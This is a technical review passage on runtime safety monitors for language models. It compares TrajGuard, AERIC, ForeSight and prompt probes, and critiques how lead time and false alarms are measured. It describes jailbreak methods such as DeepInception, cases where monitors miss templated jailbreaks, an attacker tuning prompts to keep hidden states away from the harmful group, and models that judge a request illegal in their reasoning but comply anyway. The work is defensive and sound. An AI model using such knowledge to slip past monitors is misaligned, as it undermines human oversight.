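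It is also surprising that the hazard head does better than chance here. The last token of a long unsafe response comes well after the onset, so its label is 0. A head that had learned this label perfectly would score the end of such a response no higher than the end of a safe one. The head has probably learned general signs of harm that are present both before and after the onset, which is expected if lookahead depends on shared features. Alternatively, some test responses may be so short that their last tokens are close to the onset.

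*AERIC* separately counts alarms within the first 64 tokens of responses to harmful prompts, but the point where harm begins isn't marked, so these counts don't give a lead time either.

### TrajGuard and the drift towards harmful states

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the hidden states through the whole response to detect a sustained drift. It targets jailbreak prompts, which often disguise a harmful request. In the paper's measurements, the hidden states of jailbreak prompts lie between those of harmless and openly harmful prompts, and the states move towards the harmful group as the model answers. On average, Llama-2-7B's states stayed on the safe side for more than 37 tokens, while Vicuna-7B's crossed over almost immediately.

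TrajGuard works as follows:

1. Before deployment, collect the model's hidden states on 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions, and record the centre and spread of each group at eight selected layers.
2. For each new token, measure the distance from its hidden state to both centres, adjusted for the spread of each group. The raw risk score is the distance to the harmless centre minus the distance to the malicious one.
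3. Smooth the score over the last eight tokens, average it across the layers, and apply a moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.2.
4. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, pause and ask a judge whether the response so far is unsafe. In the main tests, the judge is the monitored model itself with a special prompt.
5. Stop the response if the judge finds it unsafe. Otherwise, reset the score to zero and continue.

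Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard on four models with 12 kinds of jailbreak and 100 harmful requests. Averaged over the models, about 65% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 5% with TrajGuard. Qwen3Guard, which checked only the prompts, reduced the rate to 8%, though it did slightly better than TrajGuard on Mistral-7B. TrajGuard's advantage was clearest on DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction. Between 31% and 35% of these attacks got past Qwen3Guard, while 6% to 19% succeeded against TrajGuard.

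TrajGuard needs its judge to avoid false alarms. On harmless prompts tested with Vicuna-7B, it raised the false-positive rate by 1.0 percentage point with the judge and by 18.4 points without it. A version that dropped the hidden-state monitor and called the judge every 40 tokens also added 1.0 point, but it delayed each response by 750 milliseconds, compared with 190 for the full system. The hidden-state monitor saves time by deciding when to call the judge. The comparison covers only false alarms and delay, so it doesn't show whether the monitor also catches more attacks.

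TrajGuard stopped the kind of attack it caught soonest after 18 tokens on average, and DeepInception attacks after 86. Like SCM's 18%, these counts are measured from the start of the response, so they don't show how far ahead of the harmful text TrajGuard acted. The judge's instructions count a response as unsafe if it provides harmful help or "moves toward" doing so, which allows the judge to approve some early stops. But it relies mainly on the text already written, so it is likely to reject a forecast when that text still looks harmless.

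TrajGuard's smoothing is also slower than AERIC's. With an ordinary eight-token mean (TrajGuard uses one that drops outliers), the score would take 15 tokens to cover 90% of a sudden jump, and the rule requiring three tokens in a row above the threshold would add two more. A response whose hidden states looked harmful from the first token could run for about 17 tokens before it reached the judge, close to the fastest average in the test. Requiring only one token above the threshold reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B from 5% to 2%, but raised false positives on harmless prompts by 8.9 points instead of 1.5.

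### Access to the model and refitting

Like other monitors that read hidden states, AERIC and TrajGuard require access to the model and must be fitted separately to each one, but AERIC adds very little delay. In its timing test, Qwen3-8B wrote responses of up to 64 tokens. The average time per response rose from about 1.16 seconds to 1.19 with AERIC and to 2.09 with Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B. It rose to 3.03 seconds with ShieldGemma and 3.69 with WildGuard, both of which reread the growing response every eight tokens. A service could hide some of this delay by checking text in the background, as SentGuard does, but it would still have to do the computation.

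Liu and colleagues call TrajGuard "training-free", but its centres, layers and threshold all depend on the model. Refitting a monitor to a new model takes fairly little work if the operator has the weights. AERIC, for example, was trained mainly on 1,024 FineHarm examples and 1,024 pairs of safe and unsafe responses, which an operator can run through a new model. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes separate probes for 29 open models, all trained with the same method.

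Access to the weights can also help an attacker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows both the model and the monitor could search for prompts that keep the hidden states away from the harmful group. They also expect that new kinds of attack and specialised fields such as medicine and law may require new reference data.

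## Forecasting before the answer has begun

The earliest warning comes before the model has written any of its answer. The monitor reads the prompt, the first token of the response, or the reasoning that some models write before they answer. If it predicts harm, the operator can refuse at once, so the user sees nothing unsafe and the operator saves the computation of generating the rest of the response.

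The drawback is that most of the random choices in a sampled response are still to come. Suppose 30% of the responses to a prompt are harmful. A monitor that reads only the prompt can do no better than estimate 30%. If it must label the response safe or unsafe, its best choice is "safe", which is wrong 30% of the time. Suppose also that half the responses begin with "Sure", of which 58% are harmful, and half begin with "I", of which 2% are harmful. After one token, the best labels are "unsafe" for "Sure", which is wrong 42% of the time, and "safe" for "I", which is wrong 2% of the time, so the overall error rate falls to 22%. How much a monitor gains by waiting depends on how far the prompt already determines whether the response will be harmful.

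### Probes that read only the prompt

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last prompt token, at layer 18 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe predicts something about the whole response, such as whether the model will refuse. They labeled each training prompt by letting the model finish its response and recording what it did.

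Many prompts don't settle the outcome, so the probe needs a way to abstain. Ashok and May borrow one from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to calibrate a classifier's confidence. They choose the lowest confidence threshold q that satisfies:

(correct predictions with confidence of at least q) / (all predictions with confidence of at least q) ≥ 0.9

On a new prompt, the system uses the probe's prediction if its confidence reaches q, and otherwise lets the model generate as usual. If no threshold qualifies, the probe abstains on every prompt.

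Ashok and May also cite a provable bound on the error. The standard conformal theorem guarantees that the set of labels the method returns contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, averaged over new prompts from the same source as the held-out ones. It doesn't guarantee any accuracy on the prompts where the probe is confident, which are the ones the 0.9 rule covers. That rule relies on an observed success rate, which has sampling error. If 45 of 50 confident held-out predictions are correct, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and searching for the lowest threshold that passes makes it more likely that the chosen one passed by chance. In a test of whether responses would follow a JSON format, the accuracy of confident predictions was as low as 84%.

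The rule also counts missed harm and false alarms equally. If 5% of responses are harmful, a probe that always predicts "safe" is right 95% of the time and meets the target without catching any harmful response. An operator would need to limit each kind of mistake separately. Some conformal methods that run during generation limit false alarms directly.

The probe made confident predictions far more often on some tasks than on others. On WildJailbreak, a set of malicious and harmless prompts, it confidently predicted whether the model would refuse for 83% of the prompts. On two sets of questions that included unanswerable ones, it made confident predictions for 44% and 15%. On all three sets, over 90% of the confident predictions were correct. The probe was confident on only about 4% of prompts when predicting whether the model would have low confidence in its answer. It did no better than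 chance at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, probably because the model's hidden states don't contain that information.

On 27 classification datasets, the model normally wrote an explanation before choosing a label. Using the probe's confident predictions instead reduced the computation needed for generation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

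The WildJailbreak result is the most relevant to safety, but it is weaker evidence of forecasting than it looks. Ashok and May had instructed the model to refuse malicious requests, so a probe that only recognised malicious prompts would often be right. Even a classifier that counts words might do well. The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. This figure, like ProbGuard's results on attacks, means little without a false-alarm rate.

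### ForeSight and the first token

ForeSight, the monitor by Wang and colleagues, waits for one token before it predicts whether the finished response will be harmful. Its design assumes that the hidden states at that point contain a weak safety signal, spread over several layers and mixed with much irrelevant information. It extracts the signal in four steps:

1. At each layer, train a linear classifier to predict the final label, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
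2. Rank the dimensions of the hidden state by how strongly they separate harmful from harmless responses. Keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 35% of the total separation.
3. Group the dimensions that rise and fall together across the training prompts, and replace each group with its average.
4. Give more weight to layers whose classifiers did well on validation data, join the averages from all the layers, and train a small neural network on the result.

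For Llama 3.1 8B on the HarmEval dataset, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points. The published percentages imply a test set of 86 responses, so the improvement amounts to four more correct predictions.

The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen3.5 27B. Each read the complete response without the prompt and voted "safe" or "harmful". Requiring a unanimous vote removed about 24% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 13% of those from Qwen3-8B. In a separate analysis of borderline cases, ForeSight's score had only a moderate rank correlation with the number of "harmful" votes (0.34 on average).

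Wang and colleagues compared ForeSight with several other early forecasters. MULI uses the model's output scores for the first token, and Latent Guard uses complete hidden states. A RoBERTa classifier learned to predict the label from the first ten tokens of text. The judges and some existing guards also predicted the label from ten tokens, without further training. These are the average F1 scores over five datasets:

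| Monitor | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ForeSight | 73.1 | 76.7 |
| Latent Guard | 62.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 61.5 | 55.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.0 | 47.1 |
| MULI | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| RoBERTa | 44.7 | 48.2 |

The comparison between ForeSight and Latent Guard appears to mix two kinds of F1. On HarmEval with Qwen3-8B, Latent Guard has an accuracy of 97.87% and an F1 of 50.00. Both figures follow if it caught the only harmful response among 94 and raised two false alarms, and F1 was calculated for the harmful class alone. ForeSight's 98.94% and 83.06 follow if it caught the same response and raised one false alarm, and F1 was averaged over both classes. Latent Guard's F1 would be 74.5 if it were also averaged over both classes.

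The scores fit this pattern in all ten tests. Averaging over both classes in every test would raise Latent Guard's mean on Qwen3-8B from 48.5 to 71.7 and leave its mean on Llama almost unchanged. ForeSight would still lead in eight of the ten tests, but by much less on Qwen3-8B. Some of the tests are also too small to be conclusive. Only nine of the Qwen3-8B responses kept for HarmEval were harmful, and the test set seems to contain just one of them.

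The comparison with the text judges is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues state that the judges received the prompt and the first ten tokens, but the paper's printed instruction describes the judges' input as only the beginning of the response. If the instruction is accurate, the judges had far less information than ForeSight, because the hidden states after the first token also reflect the whole prompt.

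ForeSight's errors suggest that it relies partly on the prompt. It raises some false alarms when a sensitive prompt receives a safe or evasive answer, and it misses some harmful responses to prompts that use role-play or hypothetical scenarios. It also does worse on unfamiliar data. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell to about 52 on Llama and 63 on Qwen3-8B.

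Trying again takes little computation when the forecast comes after one token. In a small test on 25 prompts that had produced harmful responses, the system drew a new first token whenever ForeSight's score was high. It found a low-risk token for 21 of the prompts, and the judges rated 17 of the final responses safe. Some of these prompts might have produced a safe response on a second attempt anyway, so the test needs a comparison with first tokens redrawn at random.

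### Forecasts from a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives a monitor more to read. The reasoning can contain harmful details, so a warning before the answer protects the user only if the service hides the reasoning.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether a monitor could predict if a model would comply with a harmful request. They used open models that other developers had trained to reason about science and mathematics, which had made the models less likely to refuse. For each prompt, they stopped the reasoning after each sentence in turn, had the model answer from that point, and labelled the answer safe or unsafe. Their monitor is a linear probe applied to the model's hidden state at the end of a sentence, after that state has been compressed to 50 numbers.

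They compared it with monitors that read the text of the reasoning. ModernBERT is a small language model that they trained for the task, and the harmfulness classifier came with the StrongReject test set. The scores below are F1 for identifying safe answers after up to 500 tokens of reasoning:

| Monitor | s1.1-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 43.8 |
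| Harmfulness classifier | 51.8 | 44.0 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 26.3 |
| Random guessing | 27.0 | 22.7 |

The probe also beat seven graduate students who tried the task on 60 examples. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none. In interviews, they described relying on irrelevant clues such as the length of the reasoning.

A model may write in its reasoning that a request is illegal and that it should refuse, then comply anyway. Chan and colleagues found such cases as well as the reverse, where harmful reasoning came before a safe answer. A monitor that looks for harmful or cautious statements in the reasoning will therefore often be wrong about the answer.

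The probe's advantage is less consistent when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible threshold. The best harmfulness classifier scored slightly higher than the probe on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (53.2 against 52.7) and clearly higher on R1-Distill-Llama-8B (61.1 against 54.2). For these two models, part of the probe's lead in F1 may come from a better-placed threshold.

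The forecast's F1 rose in a nearly straight line as the probe received more of the reasoning, from about 50 before the reasoning began to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues estimate that a reliable forecast needs about half the reasoning. The starting score is well above random guessing, so a good part of the forecast comes from the prompt alone.

Probes trained on complete reasoning also worked better on partial reasoning than probes trained to predict ahead. Chan and colleagues infer that the model's answer may be largely determined early. Another possible reason is that complete reasoning provides cleaner training data, because fewer random choices separate the hidden state from the answer.

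Every prompt in these tests was harmful, so a false alarm meant the probe had mistaken a coming refusal for compliance. The tests didn't measure how often the probe would interrupt answers to ordinary requests.

### When the prompts change

A monitor that depends heavily on the prompt may fail when someone words the same request differently. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this on probes like those in SafeSwitch, a system that reads the hidden state of the last prompt token to decide whether to turn on a refusal mechanism. Doda trained the probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests. These requests appeared first on their own and then inside jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role-play or other misleading text.

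| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests inside jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but flag harmless prompts even more often. Making the probe sixteen times wider barely helped on Llama and Mistral and reduced detection on OLMo to 55.7%.

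Doda argues that the evidence of harm appears earlier in the prompt and has faded by the last token. In some of the missed jailbreaks, Doda found the original request word for word. The probe's highest score within the request averaged 0.998 on Llama, compared with 0.174 at the last token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the highest score anywhere in a harmless XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998. A monitor that used the highest score flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt.

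Doda's repair is to judge the whole sequence of hidden states. It compresses each one to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as movement between a few unobserved conditions. One is fitted to harmful prompts and the other to harmless ones. The score for a prompt of T tokens is:

s = (1/T)·[log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

Here z₁ to z_T are the compressed hidden states, and each p is the probability density one of the models assigns to the sequence. A positive score means the sequence fits the harmful prompts better. With a threshold chosen using only the plain training prompts, this method caught 97.0% to 98.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6.0% to 15.0% of the XSTest prompts.

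That is a large improvement on both measures, but the method may be detecting the templates more than the requests inside them. The evaluation didn't include harmless requests in the same templates, which would test this. Prompt length may also contribute, since longer prompts tended to score higher in five of the six groups that Doda checked. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool and recommends combining it with the last-token probe. Doda also recommends testing it on jailbreaks of controlled length and against attackers who adapt to it.

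A detector based on entropy failed more severely. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured how uncertain a model is about the next token at each position in a prompt. They applied the model's output matrix to hidden states from a middle layer, which gives a rough probability p(v) for every token v in the vocabulary, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p(v)·log p(v)

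Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when one dominates. On Llama and Qwen, the detector's score is the share of steps at which entropy falls. If the entropy values are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, entropy falls at three of the four steps and the score is 0.75. On Gemma, where the pattern is reversed, the score is the share of steps at which entropy rises.

On Llama, the average AUROC was 0.941 with ordinary harmless prompts but fell to 0.348 when Nikolenko and colleagues used harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful ones. Qwen fell from 0.941 to 0.347, and Gemma from 0.759 to 0.436. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks the harmless prompt as more dangerous than the harmful one. Reversing the score would not fix this, because the detector would then fail on ordinary prompts.

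Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the detector responds to a prompt's structure, not to whether its meaning is harmful. They expect fewer problems in normal use, where most harmless prompts are routine requests. Some of the JailbreakBench labels are also debatable. "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste" is clearly harmless, but the harmless set also includes a request for an email that asks a user for login credentials. Length could also be a factor, since it affects entropy and the comparison didn't control for it.

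Like Doda's, this test labels prompts without checking how the model would have answered. A monitor that misses a jailbreak the model would have refused is wrong about the prompt but not about the response. The failures therefore show that these detectors classify prompts unreliably, but the number of harmful responses they would let through could be lower than the number of jailbreaks they miss.

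Nikolenko and colleagues suggest improving the entropy detector by combining several layers, training a better translation from middle layers to token probabilities, and adding hidden-state probes or signals from the response. They also propose tracking entropy while the model writes its answer. The warning would then come later, but it would draw on evidence from the response itself.

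## How lead time is measured

A monitor that waits for part of the response has better evidence but gives less warning. To judge whether waiting is worthwhile, an operator needs to know how far ahead of the harm the alarm comes. Papers on runtime monitors report earliness in at least six ways, and most of these measures count from the start of the response rather than from where the harm begins. An alarm at token 10 is a warning if the harm begins at token 30 and a late detection if it begins at token 8, but these measures give both the same value.

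### What a halt does to a response

In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe what happens when a monitor stops a response partway through. The monitor reads the first a tokens and decides whether the service may show the next one. If it decides against, the response falls into three parts:

- tokens 1 to a, which the user has already received
- token a + 1, which the model has written but the service withholds
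- tokens a + 2 to T, which the model never generates (T is the length the response would have had)

Let o be the onset. The user receives no unsafe text if a is smaller than o, so that the lead time, o − a, is at least one token. With a lead of exactly one, the first token withheld is the first unsafe one. With a longer lead, the user is no better protected, and the service also withholds o − a − 1 safe tokens. If the lead is zero or negative and everything from the onset onwards is unsafe, the user has received a − o + 1 unsafe tokens.

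Bar-Shalom and colleagues call the average of a/T the token coverage, where a/T is 1 for a response that runs to the end. One minus the token coverage is the token savings, which combine the withheld token with those the model never generated. Combining them matters little because each halt withholds only one token. A bigger problem is that halving a harmless answer saves as many tokens as halving a harmful one. The framework therefore also measures the share of responses that users receive in full and the selective risk, which is the share of the delivered text that is bad.

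Their halting tests cover hallucination (here, claims that a supplied source doesn't support) rather than unsafe text, but they show how the measures are related. On question-answering responses from Llama-2-13B, one setting delivered 90% of the text, reduced the hallucination rate by more than 43% and left 73% of the responses complete. These figures imply that the monitor stopped the other 27% after about 63% of their length on average (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.63 ≈ 0.90). The figures don't measure how many of those stops came before the first hallucinated word. The monitor also scored the text in windows of eight tokens, so an alarm's position is known only to within eight tokens.

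### Four responses under each measure

Suppose a monitor watches four harmful responses of 50 tokens each, and everything from the onset onwards is unsafe:

| Response | Onset | Alarm | Lead time | Unsafe tokens delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 10 | −2 | 3 |
| D | 40 | never | none | 11 |

The common measures give very different impressions of this monitor. The last row assumes that the first unsafe sentence starts at the onset and is ten tokens long.

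| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| First-alarm index (mean position of the alarm) | 10 | The onset, and the missed response |
| Mean lead time among detected responses | 6.7 tokens | The missed response, and the spread |
| Share of tokens seen before the alarm | 20% | The onset, and the missed response |
| Trigger coverage (share flagged by token 10) | 75% | The onset |
| Token savings | 60% | Whether the lost text was unsafe |
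| Share caught before the onset | 50% | How early or late each alarm came |
| On time, late or missed, judged at the end of the first unsafe sentence | 75%, 0%, 25% | Whether the user saw unsafe words first |

The mean lead of 6.7 tokens comes almost entirely from response A. The median is 2, and the monitor caught only two of the four responses before the onset. The mean can also fall when a monitor improves. If the monitor had caught response D at token 45, five tokens late, the user would have seen less unsafe text, but the mean lead would have dropped to 3.75. A mean lead is therefore hard to interpret without the miss rate.

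The share of tokens seen depends on how long the responses are. If these four responses had run to 100 tokens with the same onsets and alarms, the monitor would have raised its alarms after 10% of the text instead of 20%, but with the same lead time. SCM's 18% is a share of this kind. Trigger coverage depends on the choice of cutoff. In the example it is 75% by token 10 but zero by token 9, so a single cutoff can make a monitor look better than it is or hide most of its alarms. *AERIC*'s count of alarms within 64 tokens has this weakness.

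A monitor that raises an alarm at token 1 of every response has lead times of 29, 11, 7 and 39 tokens on the four responses, with a mean of 21.5. Its first-alarm index is 1, it reads 2% of the tokens, its token savings are 98%, and all its alarms are on time. It beats the first monitor on every measure in the table, although its alarms contain no information about the responses. On a test set of only harmful responses, none of these measures can distinguish it from an excellent forecaster. Telling the two apart requires measuring the false-alarm rate on harmless responses.

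### BRT-Align's claim of 7 to 10 tokens

Karnik and Bansal claim that the tube version of BRT-Align anticipates harmful completions 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. They base their discussion of timing on a table of first-alarm positions for unsafe responses that the monitors correctly flagged:

| Model | Tube version | Final-label version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.80 | 13.54 | 5.74 |
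| Llama2-7b | 10.15 | 13.40 | 3.25 |
| Ministral-8B | 11.75 | 14.44 | 2.69 |
| Falcon-7B | 7.44 | 10.06 | 2.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.30 | 28.87 | 16.57 |

The table doesn't report where the offensive text begins, so lead time can't be calculated from it. For Falcon-7B, an average alarm position of 7.44 would give ten tokens of warning only if the offensive text began around token 17 on average, and the average alarm would be late if the text began around token 5.

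The claimed range also doesn't match the difference between the two versions, which averages 6.2 tokens and ranges from 2.6 to 16.6. It most resembles the alarm positions, three of which lie between 7.4 and 10.2. If the range was taken from those positions, it describes how much of the response the monitor had read, not how much warning it gave.

BRT-Align can probably give some warning before a model writes unsafe text. In one of Karnik and Bansal's examples, a model continues a sentence about a footballer and reaches an insult at about the 38th word. They report that the monitor signalled a risk before the insult appeared, but a single chosen example doesn't establish the average lead time.

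Karnik and Bansal could test the claim without new annotation. They define onset as the first token at which their safety margin is zero or below, so subtracting the alarm position from the onset position gives a lead time for each response. To support the claim, they would need to report the median and spread of these lead times, the share that are positive, the number of missed responses, and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. They would also need to compare the two versions on the same responses, since each average covers only the responses that version caught.

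Alarm position also varies widely between training runs, which the average doesn't show. For Ministral-8B, the tube version's alarm position over five runs has a mean of 11.75 tokens and a standard deviation of 8.06, so one trained copy could typically raise its alarm near token 4 and another near token 20. An operator would use only one copy and would need to know how early that copy raises its alarm.

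The BRT-Align abstract also claims that the method detects unsafe text earlier than the baselines do, but the timing table covers only the two versions of BRT-Align. SaP, which flagged nearly everything on Llama2-7b, may well have raised alarms earlier than either version.

### Where the harm begins in the test data

The Qwen Team's QwenGuardTest includes 813 responses annotated with the sentence where the harm begins. Kavumba and colleagues judge timing against the end of that sentence because its opening words are usually neutral and the annotators didn't mark an exact token.

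Giving equal credit to any monitor that acts before the unsafe sentence ends is a reasonable way to use sentence labels, but it measures forecasting poorly. A forecaster that acts ten tokens before the harmful detail gets the same score as a detector that acts ten tokens after it, as long as the sentence hasn't ended.

Another limitation is that in 91% of the responses (about 740 of 813), the first sentence is already unsafe, so a monitor can base a forecast only on the prompt and a few opening words. Only about 73 responses contain a complete safe sentence before the harm, and a success rate measured on so few can have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. A modest difference between a forecaster and a boundary detector could therefore easily go undetected.

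The Qwen Team's rule counts an alarm before the marked sentence as a miss, while the rule Kavumba and colleagues use counts it as on time. The two rules rarely give different results on this set because about 91% of the responses have no text before the marked sentence.

All 813 responses are unsafe, so a monitor's precision is always 100%, and its F1 depends only on how many responses it misses. StreamGuard's miss rate of 4.9%, for example, gives an F1 of 2 × 0.951/(1 + 0.951), or 97.5%. The false-alarm figures come from XSTest, which contains a different kind of text, so they don't show how often StreamGuard would stop safe responses that resemble the 813.

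To check Kelp's assumption that harmful responses begin harmlessly, Li, Wu and colleagues had the language model Kimi-K2 find the first harmful word in each response. Only 1.25% of the responses had it among their first ten words, and most had it later.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If the first sentence has 25 words and its first harmful word is at position 15, an annotator would mark that sentence as unsafe, while Kimi-K2 would place the onset after the first ten words. The next range that Li, Wu and colleagues report, positions 10 to 49, could cover the rest of the first sentence and one or two more.

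The responses in Kelp's benchmark also differ in that they come from recent chat models and can run to 2,048 tokens. In one example, the model opens with an ethical disclaimer about a hypothetical exercise and only later describes how to find weaknesses in a computer system. A preamble like this gives a monitor much more time. The labeled position of the first harmful word is also somewhat uncertain. Kimi-K2 agreed with human judgments on 97% of responses in a test of safety labels, but that figure measures agreement on whole responses, not on this position.

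These differences limit what a lead time can show about a monitor. A monitor that needs at least one token of the response can lead by at most o − 1 tokens, which is 99 if the harm begins at token 100 but only 9 if it begins at token 10. The same monitor could therefore have a long average lead on responses with preambles and almost none on QwenGuardTest. Researchers could make results easier to compare by reporting how many safe tokens came before each onset. In the four-response example, the monitor's lead was 20 of a possible 29 tokens on response A but only 2 of a possible 11 on response B.

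### Converting tokens to time

Kavumba and colleagues compare guards with different tokenizers by converting each growing sequence of Qwen tokens back into text and giving that text to every guard. This puts the positions of all alarms on the same scale. An operator, however, needs the service to act before the first unsafe token reaches the user, and whether it can do so depends on time.

If the model writes one token every g milliseconds and the monitor takes d milliseconds to reach a decision, the time left to act is:

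usable time = (o − a)·g − d

Kavumba and colleagues measured decision times of 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds for the guards they tested. The ratios they report imply that Llama 3 8B took about 9.8 milliseconds to write each token and Llama 3 70B took about 100 milliseconds. With a lead of one token, the slowest guard would have about 0.3 milliseconds to spare on the smaller model and about 90 milliseconds on the larger one. They conclude that a decision to block would typically arrive before the user saw another token. But on the smaller model, a slight network delay would change that.

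A separate guard also has to keep up with the model. At 9.5 milliseconds per decision, it can check about 105 tokens per second. If the model wrote 200 tokens per second, the guard would have checked only about 53 tokens by the time the model had written 100, and it would keep falling further behind. The operator would have to use a faster guard or check only every second token.

Smoothing and confirmation rules can use up more of the warning than the computation does. *AERIC*'s moving average, for example, can delay an alarm by six tokens when the threshold is high. A rule that requires two flagged tokens in a row adds one more. The table below combines these delays with a decision time of 9.5 milliseconds, rounding the times to the nearest ten milliseconds:

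| Raw score rises before the onset by | Lead after both delays | Usable time at 10 ms per token | Usable time at 100 ms per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 9 tokens | 80 ms | 890 ms |
| 10 tokens | 3 tokens | 20 ms | 290 ms |
| 6 tokens | −1 token | none | none |

The alarm position should be the point at which the complete rule triggers action by the service. Measuring lead from the first rise in the raw score would overstate the warning by seven tokens in every row. Li, Wu and colleagues make a similar point about SCM, which they say stops a response only after four consecutive harmful tokens. If SCM flags only tokens from the onset onwards, its lead can be no better than −3.

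Monitors that run inside the generating model slow the whole response slightly, but they can produce a verdict before the next token appears. Kelp adds about 0.4 milliseconds per token on Qwen3-8B, which takes about 22 milliseconds per token without it. *LEMON*'s faster version adds 2.6 milliseconds per token on Llama-2-13B. The monitor's own network takes only 0.3 milliseconds of that, and most of the rest goes to extracting the attention maps and maintaining the graph built from them.

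The speed of the model also determines what an operator can do with a warning. Ten tokens take a tenth of a second at 10 milliseconds per token and one second at 100 milliseconds. A program can stop the response in that time, but a person can't read it that quickly. Karnik and Bansal suggest human review as one possible use of an alarm, which would require the service to pause the response.

For stopping a response, a short lead has about the same value as a short display delay. If the service always holds back the latest b tokens, and the decision time is negligible, the user sees no unsafe text as long as:

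(o − a) + b ≥ 1

Delaying the text by b tokens makes up for b tokens of missing lead, and the user waits for them only once, at the start of the response. If BRT-Align's claimed warning of 7 to 10 tokens were confirmed, a service could get the same protection from a monitor with no lead by delaying the text by 0.07 to 0.1 seconds on a model that takes 10 milliseconds per token. On a model that takes 100 milliseconds per token, the delay would be 0.7 to 1 second, which users would be more likely to notice. In the four-response example, holding back three tokens would have kept all the unsafe text in response C off the screen. No delay would have helped with response D, because the monitor never raised an alarm.

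## How false alarms are counted and limited

An operator has to weigh how early a monitor gives warning against how many false alarms it raises. False alarms are hard to count in a live service because stopping a response prevents the operator from seeing whether it would have become unsafe.

### Recovering the missing ending

In a test, researchers can record an alarm and let the response continue. *AERIC* first lets the model write each response, up to 128 tokens, then checks where each guard would have raised its first alarm. It tests all the guards on the same responses, so chance differences in the text can't explain differences between their alarms.

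That test used greedy decoding. Under sampling, even correct forecasts produce false alarms. If a monitor raises 100 alarms when the true risk of unsafe text is 30%, about 70 of them will count as false. So a high share of false alarms may mean that the monitor is poor, or only that the operator chose a low threshold.

To judge whether an individual alarm was reasonable, researchers can return to the token where it went off and sample several continuations from the same model. If 5 of 16 are unsafe, a 30% forecast was reasonable however the original text ended. Resampling takes a lot of computation, but checking the forecasts as a group requires only one ending per alarm. If the forecasts are accurate, the share of unsafe endings across 100 alarms with a 30% forecast should usually fall between 21% and 39%.

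An operator can use both methods on live traffic by finishing the stopped responses offline, where no user sees them. The operator still can't learn how the user would have replied, which matters when harm builds up over a conversation.

The definition of failure also affects the number of false alarms. De Negri and colleagues treat a response as healthy if it falls into a repetition loop but then ends by itself. An alarm on such a loop counts as false, so their false-alarm rates are, if anything, too high.

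### From tokens to responses

A monitor checks a response at every token, and one mistake is enough to stop it. If each token of a safe response has a probability p of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm in n tokens is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the per-token false alarm rate p is 0.1%, the monitor would flag about 10% of safe responses with 100 tokens, 39% of those with 500, and 86% of those with 2,000. To flag only 5% of safe 500-token responses, p would have to be about 0.01%.

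Real scores aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that without independence, the response-level rate can lie anywhere between the per-token rate p and n·p. In the 500-token example, the range is 0.1% to 50%. More data on individual tokens can't narrow this range, so researchers have to measure the false-alarm rate on whole responses.

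The chance of a false alarm also grows over a whole conversation or task. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per opportunity becomes a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent opportunities and 64.2% over twenty.

Response length can also make a monitor look better than it is. De Negri and colleagues included a chance baseline that flags each token with the same small probability. When they set it to flag 5% of healthy responses, it caught 29% to 35% of the failures, because failing responses ran to the 4,096-token limit while most healthy ones ended much earlier. Safety tests may have the same bias, since a refusal is often shorter than a harmful answer.

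### Confirmation rules and smoothing

Many monitors reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged tokens in a row. If mistakes were independent, requiring two in a row would cut the false alarm rate in the 500-token example from 39% to about 0.05%. Correlation between mistakes removes most of this benefit. If half of the wrongly flagged tokens were followed by another, the rate would be about 22% without the rule and 12% with it.

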